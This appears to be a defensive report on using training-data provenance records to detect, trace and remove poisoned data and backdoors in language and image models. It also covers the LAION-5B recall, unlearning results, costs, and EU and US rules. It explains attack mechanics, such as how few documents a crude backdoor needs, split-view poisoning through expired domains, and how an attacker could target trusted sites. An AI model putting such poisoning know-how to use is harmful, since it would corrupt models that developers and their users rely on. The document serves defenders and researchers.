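The numbers from the memory study don't apply to training. An agent retrieves a few memories for each question, and false memories outrank true ones by matching the question's wording. During training there is no question to match, and every document the developer keeps can affect the model. The 1.2% share of false memories therefore can't be used to estimate how much poisoned data a training set can tolerate, and the margins of 0.175 and 0.544 have no equivalent in training.

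A limit on untrusted material would also protect a training set much less than it protects a small set of memories. A limit of one memory in 15 leaves room for one false statement. A limit of 10% on a billion training documents would leave room for 100 million untrusted ones, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to create a crude backdoor.

The argument about screening also applies to training data, because a plausible false sentence is no easier to recognise in a training document than in a memory. Distrusting a whole channel still means losing the true information it carries. Laundering may be an even bigger problem in training, where pipelines rewrite text on a large scale. If a model translates a forum post into French and the developer files the result under "in-house translations", a stranger's claim will be trusted as if it came from the developer.

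A simple rule would prevent that:

trust of the output = lowest trust of any input

The rule works poorly if the developer counts the translation model as an input. Most language models have learned from web text, so everything they write would be labeled untrusted, and the label would no longer distinguish anything. It seems more useful to keep two labels, one for the source documents and one for the model that rewrote them.

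### Reject the source, or read it first?

Carlini and colleagues write that for general web data, "any notion of which domains to trust is ad-hoc at best". Nobody reviews the whole web, and a page can change completely between visits. The agencies adopt this view for crawled data, but they generally advise using only authoritative sources where possible. The two positions are compatible if a developer can carefully judge a few dozen sources but not millions of domains.

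A weak signal can still help investigators decide what to inspect first. Carlini and colleagues used changes of ownership to decide where to look, but did not treat them as proof of an attack.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A developer scores each website from 0 to 1:

score = 0.2 × age + 0.3 × reputation + 0.2 × named editor + 0.3 × agreement with other sites

| Website | Age | Reputation | Named editor | Agreement | Score |
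|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| Charity's lapsed domain, now in a stranger's hands | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.79 |
| Town museum | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Local history site in Welsh | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.38 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the developer keeps the stranger's site and rejects those of the museum and the Welsh historians. The stranger's site inherited its age and links from the charity, and the stranger only needs to leave the old text and the editor's name in place for it to pass. The Welsh site scores badly because few other websites link to it or cover the same subjects, but that lack of coverage elsewhere also means its content would be hard to replace.

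Now suppose that the whole collection has 1 billion documents, 300,000 of them in Welsh, and that 1,000 English documents are poisoned. The threshold removes 5% of documents from large sites, 60% from small English sites and 95% of those in Welsh. The poison is spread like this:

| Group | Documents | Kept | Poisoned documents | Poisoned documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites | 600 million | 570 million | 200 | 190 |
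| Small English sites | 399.7 million | 160 million | 800 | 320 |
| Welsh sites | 300,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 0 |

The developer loses 270 million documents to remove 490 poisoned ones. The alternative is to keep the low-scoring sites but run a more expensive detector over their documents. With the same assumptions as in the earlier example, 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the choices compare as follows:

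| Policy | Documents the detector reads | Clean documents lost | Welsh documents lost | Poisoned documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject sites below 0.6 | None | 270 million | 285,000 | 510 |
| Run the detector on sites below 0.6 | 270 million | 270,000 | 285 | 534 |
| Run the detector on every site | 1 billion | 1 million | 300 | 50 |

Using the score to choose what to inspect removes almost as many poisoned documents as rejecting the low-scoring sites, and keeps nearly all the clean text. It requires 270 million detector readings, and if the detector's mistakes are concentrated in Welsh text, it would remove far more than 285 Welsh documents. Both policies leave more than 250 poisoned documents because neither examines the high-scoring sites. An attacker who knew about the threshold would target those sites, so the developer should also run the detector on a random sample of them.

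Losing coverage can also make a model easier to poison. After the strict threshold, the remaining 15,000 Welsh documents would probably come from a handful of large sites, such as the Welsh edition of Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 22 of the 35 non-English editions they studied were easier to poison than the English one. A model trained on the remaining documents would be worse at Welsh, and anyone who could edit those few sites would have more influence over what it learned. A developer who must use a threshold should therefore set it separately for each language and have someone who reads the language check what it removes.

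## How does a provenance record help to find and remove bad data?

A trust score is a guess about documents that nobody has read. If the records show which source each document came from, a developer can also judge a source by training the model without it and seeing what changes.

### Training with and without a source

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a filter in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. They had in mind systems such as sensor networks, where an attacker can usually take over some of the devices but not all of them. The developer needs a provenance field that the attacker can't forge, such as a device's identifier, and a small set of examples known to be good. The filter has five steps:

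1. Group the untrusted examples by source.
2. Train one model on all the groups and another on all but one.
3. Measure the accuracy of both models on the trusted examples.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, delete that group permanently.
5. Repeat with the next group.

RONI makes the same comparison for each example. Grouping examples by source takes roughly one training run per source instead, and bad examples that have no visible effect individually may have one as a group.

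In a simulation with 10 examples per device and a fifth of the devices compromised, a two-way classifier with no defence was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The source filter raised this to 75%, while an improved version of RONI reached only 51%. Perfect filtering would have given 90%. But the filter can also lower accuracy. With 50 examples per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, accuracy was 83% with the filter and 86% without it, probably because the filter deleted data from uncompromised devices. The simulation was also simpler than real life, since every compromised device sent only poisoned data.

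A second version is for developers who have no trusted examples. They hold back half of each source's data for testing, and when they judge a source, they leave its data out of the test too, because bad data there would distort the result. Baracaldo and colleagues illustrate this with 30 poisoned points added to 200 good ones. Deleting the poisoned points only from the training data lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the model's predictions no longer matched the poisoned test points. Deleting them from the test data as well raised accuracy to 93%. Without source labels, developers wouldn't know which test points to leave out.

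The filter can easily miss a backdoor, because Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that the attacker wants to lower the model's overall accuracy. Suppose a model scores 91.2% with a poisoned source and 91.0% without it, because the source also contains plenty of useful text. No test question contains the trigger, so the backdoor doesn't affect the score, and the developer keeps the source. In a later summary, Baracaldo (2018) recommends a different method for backdoors, activation clustering, which groups training examples by the activity they cause inside the model.

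Once someone discovers the trigger, though, the developer can include it in the test, and comparing sources becomes a good way to find where a backdoor came from.

### One bad source among 64

Suppose users discover a backdoor in a model trained on 64 sources. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, the developer should first search the training data for it, which may find the bad data in minutes. But suppose the trigger is a very formal writing style, which a text search can't find.

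The developer leaves out half of the sources, retrains, and tries some formal requests. If the backdoor has gone, the bad source is in the half left out, and if not, it is in the other half. Each further run leaves out half of the remaining suspects and puts everything else back. If source 23 is the bad one, the search goes like this:

| Run | Sources left out | Backdoor | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
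| 1 | 1–32 | Gone | 1–32 |
| 2 | 1–16 | Still there | 17–32 |
| 3 | 17–24 | Gone | 17–24 |
| 4 | 17–20 | Still there | 21–24 |
| 5 | 21–22 | Still there | 23–24 |
| 6 | 23 | Gone | 23 |

Six runs are enough because 2⁶ = 64. Leaving out one source at a time could take 63 runs. The sixth run also produces a clean replacement model, because it used every source except number 23. If source 24 had been the bad one, the developer would have identified it by elimination and needed a seventh run to get a clean model.

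That seventh run would still be a useful check. If two sources each held enough poison to create the backdoor, the backdoor would still appear in any run that left out only one of them, and the search could end at a clean source.

Halving doesn't work without source labels. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered among a billion, a random half contains about 125 of them. Leaving out one half has much the same effect as leaving out the other, so the result doesn't narrow the search. Removing documents one at a time would take up to a billion runs, and each run would still include at least 249 poisoned documents.

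Few developers could afford to retrain a large model even six times. They might be able to search with a smaller one, because Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for a crude backdoor at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so six runs of the smallest model on the largest model's text would need about 28% of the computation of one run of the largest model (6 × 0.6/13). Using a random tenth of the documents would reduce the computation further, but only about 25 poisoned ones would remain, too few to create the backdoor.

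This shortcut is an inference from experiments with gibberish, and a small model may be unable to learn a more complicated backdoor. If the backdoor doesn't appear in a small model trained on all 64 sources, the developer can't use that model for the search.

### From one bad answer back to the data

Sometimes the developer has a single bad answer and no idea what the trigger was. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) worked back from one misclassified input to the training examples responsible. Their software sorts the examples into two clusters according to how each example affects the model's parameters. It then adjusts the model so that it approximately forgets one cluster, and repeats the input that caused the error. The cluster counts as innocent if:

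loss before forgetting ≥ loss after forgetting

The loss here is low when the model gives the attacker's wrong answer with high confidence. In one test, the loss started at 0.09. After the model forgot an innocent cluster, the loss was 0.02, which means its confidence in the wrong answer had increased. After it forgot a poisoned cluster, the loss was 6.91. The software discards innocent clusters, splits what is left, and repeats the process until it can discard nothing more.

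Because this test uses the attacker's own input, it can trace a backdoor that would not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. In tests on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. Each search took between 2 and 209 minutes on one GPU. When Shan and colleagues disguised poisoned examples to resemble clean ones, the attack stopped working before the tracing did.

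The results probably don't apply to large language models. The largest training set had 2.6 million images. In the image backdoor tests, a tenth of the training data was poisoned, but a language model can learn a backdoor from a far smaller share.

Tracing produces a list of training examples, and the developer needs provenance records to connect them to a supplier or a breached server. The records also help the developer spot false positives, which Shan and colleagues worry could lead to false accusations. If 900 of 1,000 identified examples came from one supplier and the rest came from 50 others, those 50 are probably innocent.

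In federated learning, participants train on their own data and send the developer only changes to the model, so an investigator can't inspect the training examples. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) therefore traces an attack to the participants behind it.

### Influence and matching text

Influence functions estimate how much one training example contributed to an output, without retraining the model. For a training set of *n* examples, the estimate is:

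change in loss if the example is removed ≈ (1/n) × gᵀ H⁻¹ gₑ

Here g and gₑ measure how small changes in the parameters would affect the loss on the output and on the training example, respectively. H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the model's current parameters. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, so a model with 1 billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, and researchers have to approximate it.

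When Shan and colleagues used influence functions to trace a backdoor in a model trained on 50,000 images, precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, the computation hadn't finished after 15 days on four GPUs. They suspect the method does badly because poisoned examples work as a group, so each one contributes little. *TRAK* (2023) applied another attribution method to a language model, using a benchmark for finding the documents from which the model learned a fact. But those documents were abstracts used for fine-tuning, not a full pretraining collection.

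Matching text takes far less computation. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, which searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) used to train the open language model OLMo. The software sorts every position in the training data in advance by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words, so it can find the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data without reading the whole collection. It keeps the rarest matches, retrieves up to 10 documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. An average answer of 458 tokens took 4.46 seconds to trace on a machine without a GPU, although the index needed 40 terabytes of fast disk space.

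If a chatbot wrote that the bridge opened in 1887, an investigator could use such a tool to find pages with the same sentence and then look up their web addresses. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the answer. The model may have learned the date from a page with different wording. A backdoor's output may also have no useful match, for instance if it is random gibberish.

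Small changes in wording also make text harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace beat another method on snippets of 7 tokens but did much worse on those longer than 15, where the renamed variables broke the text into short fragments that appear in many programs. The comparison was preliminary, but a paraphrased web page would cause the same problem.

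For a language model, the most practical way to trace bad data is probably to use text matching to find candidate documents, look up their sources, and test whether leaving those sources out changes the model's behaviour.

### The recall of LAION-5B

Even when the records identify the bad items exactly, a publisher may be unable to recall them. LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in March 2022 as a list of about 5.85 billion image addresses and captions. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the list included 3,226 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Outside checks had confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel narrowed his search using the dataset's metadata, which included a score for how likely each picture was to be unsafe, and then compared the pictures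 with hashes of known illegal images.

LAION withdrew the dataset that month. On 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. Child protection organisations had supplied hashes of known links and images, so LAION could find matches in its records without looking at the pictures. It removed 2,236 links this way, or roughly one in 2.6 million.

A public list of these links would have guided people to illegal material, so LAION also left a much larger number of mostly harmless links out of the new version. Anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new version and delete every link that was missing, without learning which ones were illegal.

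The recall depended on people choosing to do that. Withdrawing the list did not delete images that developers had already downloaded or subsets that others had compiled and copied, and it did not change models already trained on the data. Thiel recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, unless they had suitable safeguards. The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page only in late August 2024, and other people's copies remained in circulation.

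Better records could have made the recall more effective by identifying the affected models. But most models on Hugging Face have no declared training data. Even with a complete list of affected models, LAION couldn't have deleted them from other people's computers.

### Retraining and going back

The developer also has to repair the model. *Delta-Influence* (2024) explains that the ideal result is a model equivalent to one trained from scratch without the bad data.

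Retraining achieves this only if the developer has found all of the bad data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), researchers manipulated 1% of a training set, and the harm remained even when they identified 80% of the manipulated examples and retrained without them. Similarly, if an attacker planted 2,500 documents in a language model's training data and the developer removed 80%, the remaining 500 would be twice the number needed to create a crude backdoor.

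If a developer knows that the poison came from source 23, source labels let them delete the whole source, including poisoned documents that no detector recognised. This also removes some good text, but losing one source out of 64 is usually acceptable. If another dataset had copied documents from source 23, the developer would need lineage records to find the copies.

When only some of the poisoned data has been found, altering the existing model can work better than retraining. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) weaken the parameters that are unusually important for the known poisoned examples. This also reduces the effect of the undiscovered ones, which rely on many of the same parameters. The method removed 93.72% of the poison's effect, compared with 40.68% for retraining, and lowered the model's accuracy by 1.41% on average. The tests used image classifiers, so it is unclear how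 well the method would work on a language model.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint is quick, but how much training it saves depends on when the poisoned data was used. If the poison was in the fine-tuning data, the developer can return to the model from before fine-tuning and fine-tune it again without the bad examples. Earlier checkpoints are less useful for pretraining. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a run, the first will typically appear after only 0.4% of the training. By the 40% mark, the model will have been trained on about 100 of them, probably too few for a backdoor. The developer could probably restart from that checkpoint without the bad source, but would have to repeat the other 60% of the run. This is only a calculation, so the developer should test the checkpoint with the trigger before relying on it.

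### Making a model forget

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, and it usually takes much less compute than retraining. Unlearning targets the bad behaviour more directly, for example by training the model to respond normally when the trigger appears. It works best if the developer knows the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) compared ways of recovering triggers from five language models with different backdoors. The attacks succeeded between 0% and 5.1% of the time after unlearning with accurately recovered triggers, compared with between 36% and 100% after unlearning with triggers from a widely used search method. Provenance records can help because a developer who has traced the poisoned documents may be able to read the trigger in them instead of guessing it from the model's behaviour.

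If the trigger is unknown, the developer can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that this also removes the original backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents built from Qwen3-8B, an open model, in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. Planting the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the original trigger still worked but set off the second backdoor's action. After the researchers also removed the second backdoor, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

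An attacker can make this harder by planting several backdoors. In models with two to four backdoors, adding another erased only about 36% of the originals. But training a model to ignore one known trigger disabled 52 of 60 others. *BackFlush* (2026) also adds and then removes data to eliminate existing backdoors, and reports an attack success rate of about 1%.

Earlier work on unlearning was less encouraging. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that existing methods offered limited benefit over retraining and weren't "ready for prime time". *MUBox* (2025) found that the results of unlearning in image classifiers varied greatly with the type of attack, even when the model's owner had identified the poisoned data.

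The newer results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model with backdoors they had added by fine-tuning, which may be easier to remove than ones learned in pretraining. They also knew the original triggers, so they could check whether each attack still worked, which a developer facing an unknown backdoor can't do. When they examined a repaired model, it behaved normally, but its internal activity still carried traces of the original trigger.

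Reese and colleagues also warn that after such repairs, defenders can't be certain that a model is completely clean. A developer who has identified the bad source could use unlearning to make the current model safer, then leave that source out of the next full training run.

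## What does it cost, what do the rules require, and how much is done?

Provenance records make a poisoned model cheaper to repair, but someone has to pay for them before anything goes wrong. Developers rarely publish what they spend on these records, so any budget has to combine a few measured figures with assumed prices.

### Two budgets

Most of the measured figures are for computing time and storage. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system for tying a model to its data slowed common operations by less than 11%, and Liu and colleagues' index for searching 4.6 trillion tokens took up 40 terabytes. Engineering time is much harder to estimate because it depends on how well organized the developer's pipeline already is.

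The cost of content checks depends on the size of the detector. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about 2 calculations per parameter to read a token and about 6 to train on it. If the detector has *P* parameters and the model in training has *N*, then for one pass over the same text:

computing to check / computing to train ≈ 2P / 6N = P / 3N

For a model with 100 billion parameters, a 1-billion-parameter detector would add about 0.3% to the training computation. A 70-billion-parameter detector, which might detect factual errors as well as bad writing, would add 23%.

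The budgets below are one-year estimates. The small team fine-tunes a downloaded model four times, on 100,000 examples in total. The web-scale developer has 10 billion documents containing 10 trillion tokens, and keeps the original pages as well as the text. Storage costs $240 per terabyte a year, a GPU costs $2.50 an hour, and engineers cost $150 an hour and reviewers $50. The detector wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, as in the earlier examples.

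| Cost | Small fine-tuning team | Web-scale developer |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | $6 (26 GB, mostly a private copy of the model) | $108,000 (450 TB, of which the records take 10 TB) |
| Hashing | Almost nothing | About $10 |
| Content checks | $12 (70-billion-parameter detector) | $35,000 (1-billion-parameter detector) |
| Engineering | $19,200 (two weeks to set up, then four hours a month) | $2.4 million (eight full-time engineers) |
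| Review | $1,800 (every flagged example and a random 1%) | $8,300 (a sample of 10,000 flagged documents) |
| Total | About $21,000 | About $2.55 million |
| Delay | A day before each run | Two weeks for newly crawled pages |
| Data given up | Up to 100 clean examples | About 10 million clean documents |

Engineering accounts for more than 90% of both totals. The web-scale developer's document records cost only $2,400 a year to store, so storage cost is not a good reason to discard them. Reading the documents can cost far more. Switching to the 70-billion-parameter detector would raise the cost of content checks to $2.4 million, and paying people to read all 10 million flagged documents for a minute each would cost $8.3 million.

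The last two rows, delay and lost data, have no figure because their effects depend on the product. A two-week delay hardly matters to a model that learns grammar from old books, but it could ruin one that summarises the news. Losing data can also do far more harm than the table suggests. An exact hash check on an old image list can reject most of the surviving images, and a strict source threshold can remove nearly all the text in a small language.

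The small team pays about 21 cents per example, roughly 800 times what the web-scale developer pays per document. It could get much of the benefit in two days, for about $2,400, by saving a copy of every dataset it receives, hashing it, and recording who supplied each part. A team with only a few suppliers can usually use those records to trace a bad example to its source.

### Advice that small teams can only half follow

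Costs like these help explain why the NSA and its partners advise organisations that lack the resources for due diligence not to use web-crawled data for now. The advice is sensible for a hospital choosing data for fine-tuning, since it can use its own documents instead.

But the hospital is still exposed to whatever its downloaded model learned from crawled pages. To address that risk, the agencies tell organisations to be cautious about any model whose developer won't give assurances about its training data. The hospital has little power to demand such assurances and can't check them.

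A university group that wants to train a language model from scratch has a harder choice. If everyone followed the advice strictly, only large companies could train on web data, and outside researchers would have fewer open models to examine. Using a collection that another group has already filtered and documented seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the university also checks a sample.

### A permanent log and a duty to delete

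Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in many cases require an organisation to erase their personal data, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. But an append-only log is meant to make erasure impossible. The NSA and its partners recommend such a log only "where feasible", and they accept that developers may need to delete old material because it may no longer be relevant. They don't explain how to handle a legal demand for erasure.

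The usual solution is to keep documents in ordinary storage and only their hashes in the log. If someone asks for erasure, the developer deletes the document and adds an entry with the date and the reason. The old hash stays, so the chain of entries remains valid.

A plain hash can still give away short pieces of personal data. There are only 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a graphics processor can hash them all in seconds and look for a match. To prevent this, the developer can combine each document *d* with its own random number *r* before hashing:

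logged value = H(r ‖ d)

The developer stores the random number *r* beside the document and deletes both together. If *r* is 32 bytes long, nobody can then work out the document by trying possibilities. The random numbers for 10 billion documents take up only 320 gigabytes.

Backups are another problem, because deleted documents often survive in them. If the developer encrypts each document with a separate key, destroying the key makes every copy unreadable. But someone then has to manage billions of keys, and losing one destroys good data.

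Neither method removes everything. The log might record a web address with the person's name in it, so personal details in addresses belong in the deletable store too. The model may also retain the deleted text. Once the document is deleted, investigators can't test it with a newer detector. The GDPR lets organisations keep data they need for legal claims. This exception may cover documents already under investigation, but probably not a whole collection kept in case somebody later finds poisoned data.

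Good records also make erasure easier. A developer without document-level records may be unable to find a person's data or tell which later datasets contain copies.

### What a list of sources gives away

Developers have commercial reasons to keep their sources secret. Competitors can learn from a detailed list which data are worth buying, and copyright holders can use it as evidence for a lawsuit. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires such disclosures, arguing among other things that it would expose trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law.

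Disclosure can also help attackers. In split-view poisoning, as Carlini and colleagues describe it, the only information an attacker needs is the published list of addresses. The risk is smaller if a developer publishes its sources after downloading everything, because nobody can then alter its copies by changing the websites. Some risk remains, since the developer will probably return to the same sites for its next model.

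Secrecy also weakens security. If a domain turns out to have served poisoned pages, outsiders can't tell which models were trained on them, and a company that built a product on one of those models won't know to investigate.

Developers could give full records to an auditor or regulator in confidence and publish a shorter version. They could also answer narrow questions, such as whether they crawled a certain domain between two dates. Website owners would get the answers they need without competitors learning much, although someone who asked about millions of domains could reconstruct much of the list of domains crawled.

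### What binds and what only advises

Several laws and codes now deal with training data, but they have different aims. This was the position in early October 2026:

| Text | Who it covers | Status | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Data quality and bias |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | The same | Binding from the same dates | Accuracy and security |
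| EU AI Act, Article 53 (public summary) | Providers of general-purpose models | Binding, with fines since August 2026 | Copyright and transparency |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Binding since January 2026 | Transparency |
| NIST's draft profile | Any organisation | Voluntary, unfinished | Security |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Developers and operators of AI systems | Voluntary | Security |

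Article 10 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their makers must manage where they get data and how they prepare it, and make datasets as free of errors as possible. Article 15 names data poisoning and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to it "where appropriate". For systems that keep learning, it also requires makers to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data.

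The EU AI Act's high-risk rules would be the strongest binding rules in the table for protecting training data. But the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models, came sooner. Their providers have to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers broad categories of sources and the largest domains crawled, but not hashes or the history of individual documents. Providers give the size of their text data in bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range.

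The Act also requires more detailed documentation, including where the data came from and how it was filtered, but regulators see this only on request. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

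California's AB 2013 likewise requires developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover who supplied or owns the data, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer cleaned them. A developer could complete it honestly without having checked the data for poisoning.

The voluntary texts are closer to what a security team needs. The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Under the code, developers should record at least the address of each scraped page and when they obtained it, because they may discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all. A developer can use these records to check whether a reported attack affected its data. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification and later into a European standard, EN 304 223.

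In NIST's draft, Megas and colleagues rate each security task from 1 to 3, with 1 the most urgent. Keeping inventories of data and their provenance gets a 1. They write that data provenance should be given as much weight as the origin of software and hardware. They also suggest recording changes that a training program makes to data in memory, which never appear in a stored file. Few common record formats would capture these changes by default.

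NIST released the draft on 16 December 2025 and planned to follow it with a fuller public draft in 2026. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, now uses "SI" (super intelligence) in place of "AI" and gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST held three further working sessions in April and May 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terminology among the themes of an earlier meeting. A company that builds its procedures around the draft should expect to revise them.

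A developer of a general-purpose model can therefore be fined in the EU for failing to describe the sources of its training data, while following the advice to hash, sign or re-scan that data is voluntary. The EU also has security rules for the most advanced of these models, but they mainly protect the finished model and the computers that hold it.

### Summaries that came with the fines

In August 2025, the EU began requiring developers to publish training data summaries for new models, a year before the Commission could enforce the rule. Few leading developers published them promptly. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary that December for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series models. In the spring of 2026, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* still reported none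 from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

OpenAI's summaries appeared just before enforcement began. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, more than seven months after that model's release. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines influenced OpenAI more than the duty to publish did.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, has tried to collect all of the summaries. When enforcement began, it had assessed 39 and listed 20 as missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Even the published summaries were hard to find, and the researchers came across some, including those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral, almost by accident. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* later reported that 80 had been found, but it describes many problems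 with vague or incomplete information.

In late August, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. More than 30 of the companies that received requests had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks with the office. If their answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the models itself. According to Mondaq, the requests are meant to help copyright holders and others find out whether a developer used their work, not to prevent poisoning.

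Large developers also scored poorly on openness more broadly, averaging 40 out of 100 on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. The index rated them as especially secretive about training data. The two years' scores aren't directly comparable because the researchers changed both the questions and the list of companies.

None of this shows how well developers protect their data internally. A company might publish a vague summary and keep excellent signed records, or publish a detailed summary based on a spreadsheet that nobody checks.

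### Six datasets, two publishers

The clearest public evidence that a specific defence has been adopted comes from six image datasets, which added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. The six datasets come from only two publishers, four from LAION and two from Google, where several of the researchers worked.

Of the ten datasets in the study, two were left without cryptographic hashes: VGG Face, and COYO-700M, which had only perceptual ones.

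Three more datasets, MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, came out after the researchers first made their findings public, and none included cryptographic hashes of the images. Between 0.09% and 0.24% of their data was already on expired domains. Their publishers may not have known about the problem, or may have decided that hashes weren't worth the trouble. Thirteen image datasets are too few to say much about language models, whose developers usually store the text themselves.

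### Who pays, and who benefits?

Cost can't explain the missing hashes. At 32 bytes each, SHA-256 hashes for LAION-5B's 5.85 billion images would take up 187 gigabytes, which would cost about $45 a year to store at the prices above. Hosting the images would cost far more. Carlini and colleagues estimate their size at several hundred terabytes, and storing 300 terabytes would cost $72,000 a year, excluding download charges.

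The more likely obstacle is that the curator gets almost nothing in return. Suppose adding hashes and answering questions about them takes an engineer 40 hours and costs $6,000. If 200 teams download the dataset and each would gain $100 from the lower risk of poisoning, the total benefit is $20,000. The work is worthwhile overall, but the curator pays for it while the downloaders get the benefit. Most curators give their datasets away, so they can't recover the cost by charging for them.

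Hashes can make a dataset less attractive. Researchers often choose a dataset for its size, and a strict hash check shrinks an old one by rejecting images that no longer match their recorded hashes. The curator then gets complaints about the missing images but doesn't hear about the attacks that hashes prevented.

The same thing happens further down the chain, where a developer who skips a check saves money immediately, but a backdoor might harm a customer's users two years later. Even then, the customer would struggle to show which developer's data caused it. The EU AI Act puts its main duties on those who supply models and systems, not on someone who only publishes a list of image addresses.

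Large customers can change this by making records a condition of purchase. Megas and colleagues suggest requiring vendors of AI security tools to disclose the scope of their data, and a defence ministry or a bank could refuse to buy without that information. Small customers have less influence, and free datasets have no purchase contract. A research funder could pay for a free dataset's hashes and maintenance in the original grant.

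Shared software may be the cheapest remedy. Carlini and colleagues added hash checking to img2dataset, which made it available to most downloaders at once, though each user still has to switch it on.
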